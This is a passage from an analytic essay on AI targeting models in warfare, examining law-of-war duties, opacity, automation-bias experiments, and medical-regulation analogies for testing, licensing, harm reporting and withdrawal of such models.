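- They must not attack if they can expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

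The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. But Kwik and van Engers point out in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021) that much of the law of war is also custom, which binds every state.

The treaty does not say how much doubt is too much. It cannot mean any doubt at all, or nobody could ever attack. When Britain joined, it stated that it would presume a person to be a civilian only if substantial doubt remained after its commanders had assessed the information available. Lawyers could argue about whether a one in 20 chance is substantial, but they would have to consider the chance that the particular man is a civilian, rather than the error rate for the whole list. If he is a policeman with a 41% chance of being a civilian, there is plainly doubt about him, however accurate the model is overall.

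The duty to verify depends less on the probability than on what the army could still find out. If a drone could easily watch the house for another hour, a high score does not excuse the officer from waiting. If the people inside are firing at her soldiers, she may be able to do little more to verify the target. A test that the developers completed last year can't replace this check, because it measured how often the model is right in general, not whether it is right about this man.

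Defenders of the model could answer that running a well-tested model is itself a way to verify a target, and perhaps the best one available. That is a fair point about a second model that uses different data, which would be like following up a suspicious scan with a biopsy. But the output of the model that first flagged the man can't count as verification, because it is what needs to be verified.

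Judging proportionality requires information that a score usually does not contain. The officer may learn from a score how likely the man is to be a fighter, but not whether he plans attacks or cooks for the people who do. The military value of killing him could differ enormously between those roles.

Uncertainty about who he is also affects this calculation. Suppose that two relatives are in the house and that a strike would kill all three people. If he is 95% likely to be a fighter, the list's average, the officer should expect 2.05 civilian deaths and 0.95 fighter deaths, or about 2.2 civilians per fighter. If the probability for this man is 59%, she should expect 2.41 civilian deaths and 0.59 fighter deaths, or about 4.1 civilians per fighter. An attack that is barely proportionate at the list's average may be clearly disproportionate for this man.

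The law also judges each attack separately and never requires an army to attack. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that armies used to leave many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. All 50 attacks could be lawful, and the destruction could still be far greater than before. He suggests presuming that AI-assisted strikes are unlawful if they would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He presents this as theory, not as a finding. The second rule would force armies to determine a target's value, which they cannot learn from the targeting model's score.

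### Whether the commander needs the reasons

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box*, arguing that a commander cannot properly carry out these duties without understanding the basis of a recommendation. He accepts that AI may be better than people at telling many military targets from civilians. He has doubts about harder cases, such as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A US naval handbook says there is no agreed definition of taking a direct part, so soldiers must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan thinks this is difficult for someone who doesn't know which facts the model relied on.

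He finds proportionality even harder. A model might estimate civilian deaths very well, but the advantage of destroying a bridge changes as soon as the army decides to cross the river somewhere else. A commander who does not know how the model weighed that advantage cannot tell whether its advice is out of date. Sullivan says a target is hard to verify without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it.

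The first half of that last claim is much stronger than the second. An officer clearly needs information to check, but commanders have long relied on analysts without knowing exactly how they weighed one report against another, and few people think this makes verification impossible.

Kwik and van Engers ask less of the commander. They find no rule that bans opaque AI in itself, but they conclude that using a fully opaque system could break the law, because the rules on attacks depend on what a commander can expect to happen. They don't think she can realistically trace an algorithm while lives are at stake, but they do think she needs a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in the situation she faces, including how it might react to more people in the area or to the enemy's countermeasures.

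Kwik and van Engers give the example of an American Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them. Kwik and van Engers write mainly about weapons and largely leave aside software that only gives advice. Applied to a list of names, though, their standard comes close to Wood's, since the officer needs to know what kinds of people the model is likely to get wrong, such as policemen, but not why it gets them wrong.

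In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, questions whether it is enough for a system to give acceptable answers in tests when it may be reaching them for the wrong reasons. The same faulty reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer. He does not give a firm answer to the question, but he expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to require more of it when a mistake would do more harm.

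Defenders of testing can partly answer this objection, because a test counts the wrong answers that bad reasoning produces in conditions like its own. A model can reason badly and still be right 95% of the time. The bad reasoning becomes dangerous when conditions change, as they did for the asthmatics in Caruana's study. It also matters to the officer, who has to work out whether the man on her screen is one of the people for whom the reasoning fails.

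Boothby adds that a commander may assume that a system her state has issued is lawful to use within its stated limits. That seems reasonable about the system, but she can't also assume that the man is a lawful target, because whoever approved the system never saw his file.

### Seeing the evidence without understanding the model

An officer can see the evidence behind a recommendation without understanding how the model turned it into a score. Suppose she reads in the man's file that his phone was close to a known commander's phone every night for a month, then sees on a map that the two men live in the same large block of flats. She has found a probable mistake without knowing anything about the model's internal numbers. A developer who understood all of those numbers but had never seen the phone records or the map would have missed it.

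The law requires an officer deciding on an attack to verify that the man the model flagged is a lawful target, so she most needs evidence about him. In principle, an opaque model can provide this by attaching the records it used. These must include anything that suggests he is a civilian, or she will see only the evidence for attacking him. If the score comes from hundreds of faint signals, none of which means much to a person, seeing them will not help. She can then treat the flag as the police treat an anonymous tip. They do not know how the caller found out, so they send someone to look and act on what that person finds. The army loses much of the model's speed by checking this way.

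Understanding how the model works helps people find mistakes that it repeats across many cases. The officer can discover that this man merely lives near a commander, but she sees one file at a time and may not realise that the model has made the same mistake about 300 other people. An engineer who knows that the model gives great weight to where phones are overnight could predict all of those mistakes. Boothby's worry about wrong reasons therefore mainly supports giving engineers that knowledge before anyone uses the model, while Sullivan's argument mainly supports giving officers the file.

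Kovite objects that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either, a point London made about doctors. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the words "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. When asked why, they said they liked the box or that their mothers used Tide. An analyst may be just as mistaken about why she nominated a man as a target.

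Another officer can check the reasons an officer gives for attacking a man, even if they aren't what persuaded her. If she cites an informant's report and the second officer finds it sound, the report counts against the man either way.

Kovite's account of the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 illustrates the difference. A member of the gunship's crew doubted that they had the right building and asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite rightly cites this as an example of how badly people reason, but anyone listening could have noticed that the reply assumed what the crew had questioned, whereas a score of 95 would have given them nothing to notice. The crew attacked anyway, killing about 40 civilians, so giving people a reason they can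 check does not ensure that they will check it.

### Whether people correct wrong advice

Researchers have tested this in simulations, and their results point in different directions.

In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants looked at the results of a scan and said which of several people was a terrorist. Almost none of them chose the person labelled C. In a second group, which heard that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, more than chose anyone else. Asked why, they said they trusted the AI and believed it made no mistakes.

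In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

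| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Some of these changes corrected a mistake, because random advice is sometimes right, but overall people did much worse by following it. They changed their answers more often when they were unsure. In the laboratory, participants who changed their minds had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

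The participants were not soldiers, and they could not check the symbol again because it had disappeared. They could only compare an uncertain memory with the robot's confident answer. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an officer who sees only a score, but not of one who has a file on the target to check.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. In easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI.

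That is much better than in the drone mission, and the cadets' training may be part of the reason, though the study cannot prove it. The true rates at which wrong advice overturned a right answer are probably higher. The number of trials suggests that the researchers included cases in which a person's first answer already matched the wrong advice, so there was no right answer to overturn.

Kahn and colleagues also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The researchers see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But they had decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the adviser was no more accurate when described as tested. The cadets responded sensibly to what they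 had been told, but this made them easier to mislead, which should worry anyone who relies on testing.

The largest of these experiments, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite problem. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system rather than human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no sign that they deferred to the machine, and he warns against relying too heavily on one study.

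This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a computer more than a colleague, but it does not show that they can tell its good advice from its bad. An officer who approves fewer of the AI's recommendations overall will spare some civilians and miss some fighters, without necessarily being any better at telling them apart. If more detail makes her more willing to approve, that is an improvement only when the detail would also have led her to reject a wrong recommendation. People in an experiment may also take more care than officers in a war. Fortune reported that unnamed officers said they spent only seconds checking each of Lavender's targets, although Kahn and colleagues think that this was probably incorrect.

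A very accurate model may make checking harder. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people wrongly followed automated advice more often when the system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a model is right 95% of the time, an officer sees an average of 19 sound recommendations for every bad one, and she may have stopped checking them by the time a bad one appears.

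Airports have the same difficulty, because almost no bag contains a gun. Their software adds fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and record how many they miss. An army could similarly take the civilian files it plants to test its analysts, attach high scores to them, and mix them into officers' daily work. If officers approved most of these files, the army would know that their checks gave civilians little protection.

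## Licensing, reporting harm and withdrawal

A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium has probably never read Schou's trial. She relies on a regulator who examined the evidence, journals that published it, and other doctors who report harm to patients. An officer who trusts a targeting model because it tested well also relies on strangers. She needs some of them to be able to notice if the tests were bad and do something about it.

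Medicine's safeguards developed slowly, often after scandals, and still have gaps. Most have military counterparts, at least in the United States, which publishes more about its procedures than most countries do.

### Writing the test down first

Leading medical journals will publish a trial only if the investigators registered it before enrolling the first patient. The public entry names the main endpoint, so the investigators cannot choose the best-looking outcome after seeing the results.

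Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, when investigators had to register their trials. Ordinary care had also improved, which left less room for new treatments to show a benefit, but a fall this large strongly suggests that earlier investigators had been choosing what to count as success.

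The Pentagon's equivalent of registering a clinical trial is the test plan. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. For the programmes it oversees, the office approves a plan stating what the weapon has to do and under what conditions. The public rarely sees the plan, but someone outside the programme has a copy, and that provides most of the benefit of registration.

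A targeting model needs a test plan written in advance at least as much as a drug does. The officers who described the check on Lavender gave conflicting accounts of whether it measured links to Hamas or membership of its military wing. Such a plan would have settled which of the two the check was measuring.

### Publishing the results

Registering trials doesn't help much if the failures go unpublished. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues traced 74 antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the FDA. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive.

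American law has since required sponsors to post the results of most drug trials, though some post late or not at all. The FDA could see the full results throughout, because companies had to submit their failed trials as well as their successful ones.

Armies also announce their successes first. During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles were fired at Iraqi Scuds aimed at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Over the next 19 months, officials lowered their estimates of how well the Patriots had worked.

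| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | Patriots intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds |
| After the war | US Army | success above 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army, revised | above 70% and 40% |
| September 1992 | General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor | strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements |

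The auditors meant the last figure to show that nobody had the data to say what had happened in most engagements, so it is not a success rate. American crews had portable recorders but did not use them, because commanders feared they might shut the system down. A Patriot exploding near a Scud looks like a hit from the ground, and Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break up on their own as they fell.

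Part of the decline came from how the endpoint was defined. An Army general later explained that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky. The president's number may have been accurate by that definition, but it didn't measure whether the warheads still worked, which is what people under the Scuds wanted to know.

Outsiders could correct the record because Congress asked them to look and they had access to classified material. The Patriot is also easier to assess than a model that ranks people, because a Scud is easy to identify and leaves a crater when it lands.

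### A regulator that can refuse

The FDA can keep a drug off the market even if the manufacturer wants to sell it. Fees from drug companies pay for a large part of the agency's drug reviews, so it isn't perfectly independent, but a company can't approve its own drug.

The FDA requires much less evidence for most AI devices. Their makers usually need to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which seldom requires a trial in patients. John Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by 2023. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. MASAI is therefore a poor guide to how well most medical AI has been tested. Even if a targeting model has passed the same scrutiny as a medical device, it may have had very little testing.

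DOT&E is weaker than the FDA in an important way, because its director cannot forbid the armed forces to use a weapon. He can tell the defense secretary and Congress that a weapon does not work, and for major programmes he must report before full production begins.

The office has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number was back up to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. As of February 2026, its list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for buying weapons.

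These figures come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit requested by the Senate and carried out by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the current name of the body that reassessed the Patriot. Some programmes left the list for innocent reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation, and the auditors did not report any case in which a faulty weapon was missed. But the office's own staff told the auditors that the armed forces could use the fast route to avoid tests that the law requires.

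Hegseth defends his approach as a way to deliver weapons faster. Defense News quotes him as saying that he means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some merit, because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon, just as patients can die waiting for a drug. With a targeting model, however, soldiers benefit from early delivery while civilians bear part of the risk of poor testing.

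Congress may move testing closer to the people who want the weapons. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would not be entirely new, since the armed services already have their own test agencies, but it would make an outside office more necessary.

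### Directive 3000.09

The United States adds a second layer of approval for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and, for many of these weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

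As of late 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished updating the directive. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. The last public version that the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists is from January 2023.

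The update matters for targeting models because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A model that gives analysts a list of names does not do that, so it does not need the senior review, even if the analysts spend 20 seconds on each name. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that commands weapons. That would cover a programme that picks targets and orders the strikes by itself, but not a model that produces a list for a person to approve, which is the kind people have argued about most.

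### Weapons reviews

International law requires something like a licence for new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the more than 170 states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Researchers usually estimate that about 20 states have a regular procedure for these reviews, although others may carry them out without saying so. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

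A weapons review differs considerably from drug licensing. The state that wants the weapon reviews it, and no outside body checks the result. The reviewers assess whether the weapon is lawful, which depends only partly on accuracy. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a military target is unlawful, but one with mediocre accuracy may pass. States disagree about whether software that only gives advice counts as a "means or method of warfare" under the treaty, so an army could use a model like Lavender without any review.

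Some reviews are getting faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials may grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The order covers only counter-drone systems. It does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy.

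Ten days may be enough to review a radio jammer. For an opaque model, it is enough time to read a test report, but not to ask for another test if the report leaves something out. The FDA also gives conditional approvals to drugs that improve a surrogate endpoint in serious illness, and it can require the company to complete a trial afterwards to confirm the benefit. Companies are often late with those trials. If armies copy the interim approval, they should also require further testing and set a deadline for it.

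### A label with numbers on it

A licensed drug comes with a label. The label for lithium lists the blood levels doctors should aim for and the patients they should avoid giving it to. Doctors may depart from the label, but they know when they do.

Patriot users also received a warning, but it was too vague to be of much use. The system's clock drifted further the longer it ran, which made the radar look for incoming missiles in the wrong place. On 11 February 1991 the Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the error was already noticeable after eight hours. Ten days later the office warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but didn't say how long that was. It assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours, and its clock was off by about a third of a second.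 It failed to engage a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

Israel had found the fault because it recorded data, and the recordings let engineers understand the cause exactly. No one could promise that with an opaque model. The soldiers at Dhahran needed to be told to restart the system every few hours, but they did not need to understand the cause.

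A targeting model's label would have to be as concrete as a drug's. It would specify the camera, the distances and the type of target, and rule out use where more than a stated share of vehicles are civilian. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* adds the idea of starting with a short label and lengthening it. It quotes a proposal to certify only some of a system's functions at first while tests of the rest continue, much as hospitals give junior doctors more freedom as they gain experience. An army could approve a model for warships at sea and withhold approval for trucks until it had the evidence.

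### Mefloquine after approval

Trials are too small and too short to find every harm, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Simpson and Müller use the antimalarial mefloquine to explain how a regulator might tolerate a known rate of side effects, but the drug's real history is more complicated than their example.

The FDA approved mefloquine in 1989, and it quickly became a leading drug for travellers and soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA warns about anti-malaria drug* (2013). The label already carried a warning against prescribing it for prevention to people with major psychiatric disorders or a history of seizures. It became clear only much later that the harm could last. In July 2013, 24 years after approval, the FDA (2013) added a boxed warning, its most serious kind. It had reviewed published cases and reports of patients who had been healthy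 before they took the drug. Some had developed dizziness, loss of balance or ringing in the ears after only one or two doses. The symptoms could persist for years after patients stopped taking the drug, and in some cases doctors diagnosed permanent damage.

Regulators elsewhere saw similar cases. *Neurologic and psychiatric adverse reactions associated with mefloquine*, from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, describes a patient whose vertigo lasted ten months.

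So stopping the drug does not always end the harm, though it seemed to be the main advantage that Simpson and Müller's patient had over a civilian near a target. Stopping still limits the harm, and doctors can warn the next patient.

The delay is understandable because, according to the FDA, some patients didn't suspect mefloquine and kept taking it. Anxiety and mistrust are also unsurprising in a soldier at war, so he and his doctor may not suspect his malaria tablets. Voluntary reports can't show how often the harm occurs either, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and the 2013 warning gives no rate. A regulator that had set a limit of one serious case in 1,000 patients would not have known whether mefloquine was within it.

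The persistence of Remington Nevin, a former Army epidemiologist who had studied mefloquine's side effects at length, also helped persuade the FDA to act, according to PRI's *FDA Issues its Strongest Warning on Anti-Malaria Drug Lariam* (2013). By then the US military had largely stopped using the drug, which the Los Angeles Times was already describing as "once routinely given" to American troops.

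### Counting civilians

A patient who suspects that a drug has harmed her can report it, and so can her doctor. The family of someone killed in an air strike may not know which country's aircraft dropped the bomb, let alone whether a model chose the target. The force that carried out the strike usually investigates it.

Official counts of civilian harm can be badly wrong. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published an investigation of 103 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq. They visited the sites and interviewed survivors, and found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The areas they visited may not have been typical, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

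Simpson and Müller's tolerance level requires both the number of uses and the number of harms. The FDA receives reports of harm but has only a rough idea of how many people took a drug. The coalition knew exactly how many strikes it had made but had a poor count of the dead.

The United States began to take civilian harm more seriously after August 2021, when a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military leaders defended the strike until reporters worked out what had happened. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and investigate civilian harm, and Congress passed a law requiring a new centre for civilian protection. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon intended to close the centre. Only Congress can repeal the law, but the centre could still lose most of its staff, as DOT&E did while keeping its legal mandate.

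More recent evidence is mixed. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and added material on limiting civilian harm, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A few weeks earlier, it had announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran.

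Even a good investigation of a strike will reveal nothing about a targeting model unless someone recorded that the army used one. Just as a report of a side effect should name the drug, the file on each strike should contain the model's name and version, its score for the target and what the officer checked.

It isn't clear that the Pentagon plans to monitor its models this closely. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way there, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage it. The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten is a small sample, and some of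 the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has arranged to keep the data.

### Withdrawal

Reports of harm protect people only if someone can act on them. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide, five years after approval, because a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An earlier trial had shown more heart attacks on Vioxx than on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck had suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and this plausible mechanism helped to keep a dangerous drug on sale.

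Regulators strengthened the warning on mefloquine rather than withdrawing the drug. The brand Lariam is no longer sold in the United States, but generic versions remain available because malaria can be fatal and some patients cannot take the alternatives. Most patients can, and a 2009 review quoted by The NESS (2013), a blog, found that two other preventive treatments were better tolerated than mefloquine.

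A company that supplies a targeting model may not be able to withdraw it the way Merck withdrew its drug. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, since no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its equipment during a battle. But the rule leaves the decision to withdraw almost entirely with the user, who benefits from continuing to use the model. A supplier that discovers a serious fault should at least be required to report it to someone outside the command that uses the model.

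Commanders will also find it hard to give up a model in wartime, particularly if it has replaced the analysts who used to do the work. It helps to decide beforehand what would count as failure, as health authorities do when they drop an antibiotic once about 5% of samples are resistant to it.

Suppose an army tolerates a model that is wrong about 5% of its targets, and that each month investigators can establish whether each of 60 strikes was a mistake. The army could agree to suspend the model if seven or more were. That would happen in only about 3% of months if the model's error rate were 5%, but in about 82% if the rate had risen to 15%. These figures depend on the 60 strikes resembling the rest, which they may not, because attacks destroy evidence. The rule would still be much better than leaving a commander to decide mid-campaign how many mistakes are too many.

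### What has to be secret

Armies have good reasons to keep some test results secret. If an enemy learns that a model fails in fog or when it sees trucks from a certain angle, the enemy will attack in fog or turn its trucks. For the same reason, an army can't let outsiders test a working model as freely as the researchers in Michigan tested Epic's.

Secrecy covers much more than that, though. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public version dates from 2018, according to NDTV. The United States explains how it conducts weapons reviews but does not disclose the reviews themselves. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends extending this practice to the testing of military AI. Part of its reasoning is that a state may rush untested weapons into service if it believes its enemies are doing so, and information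 about testing could reassure it. The paper acknowledges that this openness might help an enemy build more reliable weapons.

Medicine copes with secrecy better than people tend to suppose. Companies treat much of what they submit to the FDA as trade secrets. The agency's reviewers see the confidential data anyway and publish their conclusions. Reviewers with security clearance could do most of the same work on a targeting model:

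- Before testing starts, they could hold a copy of the test plan and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan.
- They could keep a set of test cases that the developers have never seen, and run the model on it themselves.
- They could draw strike files at random, compare them with outside evidence, and question the analysts involved.
- They could give legislators the full findings in secret and tell the public which endpoint they used, whether the model met its tolerance level and how many cases they could not settle.

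None of this helps an enemy hide a truck. The 1992 audit of the Patriot missile worked in much the same way. Its public finding was that the evidence was too weak to say how well the missile had performed, which revealed little that an enemy could use.

But cleared reviewers need staff, secure rooms and data, all of which are easy to cut. GAO reports that DOT&E's staff had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Reductions in secure workspace also made it harder for them to oversee programmes that involve classified information.

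### When the model changes

Lithium is the same element it was when Cade injected it into guinea pigs. If a manufacturer moves to a new factory or another company makes a generic tablet, nobody has to repeat the trials that tested whether lithium works. The company instead shows that the drug is pure and reaches the blood in the expected amounts.

There is no such shortcut for a retrained opaque model. Comparing its new internal numbers with the old ones will not show how it now behaves, and comparing overall scores isn't enough either. Suppose testers show both versions the same 2,000 civilian vehicles and each wrongly flags 40, for a specificity of 98%. The old version's mistakes are mostly delivery vans. The new version repeats only ten of the old mistakes, and its other 30 are school buses. Soldiers who had learned to be careful with vans would be worse off with the new version.

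Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results it must get before release, and what new risks the changes could bring. It can then update the device within the plan without a new application. For example, a developer might commit to retraining its software on images from a new scanner and releasing the new version only if sensitivity stays above a stated figure. The developer must apply again for changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is sensible, but a careful update plan does not make up for thin evidence about the original device.

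The 2023 version of the military's Directive 3000.09 requires developers to retest a weapon if they change it after its operational tests. A weapon that has already been through senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The directive has no counterpart to the FDA's advance plan, so officials must decide each time whether a change is substantial.

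Under the counter-drone order, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That is hard to judge for an opaque model. An engineer can usually say whether a new part in a jammer adds a danger, but people may have to review a retrained model to find out whether it needed a review.

Lawyers and philosophers have reached similar conclusions about reviews in general. Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, says learning systems need repeated legal reviews, and *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls for armies to determine when changes have in effect produced a new weapon. The White House memorandum may help, because it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for maintaining high-security systems. Some of these methods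 may stay classified.

An army that expects to retrain its models overnight, as the Americans did in Ukraine, could easily adapt the FDA's idea. Before the war, it would agree on a sealed set of images and a list of things that no version may start to flag, such as ambulances and school buses. Software could compare each new version with the old one on each image in minutes, and block the new version's release if it had started to flag anything on the list. This would have caught the mistake with the buses, but it would not replace a full test in the new conditions.
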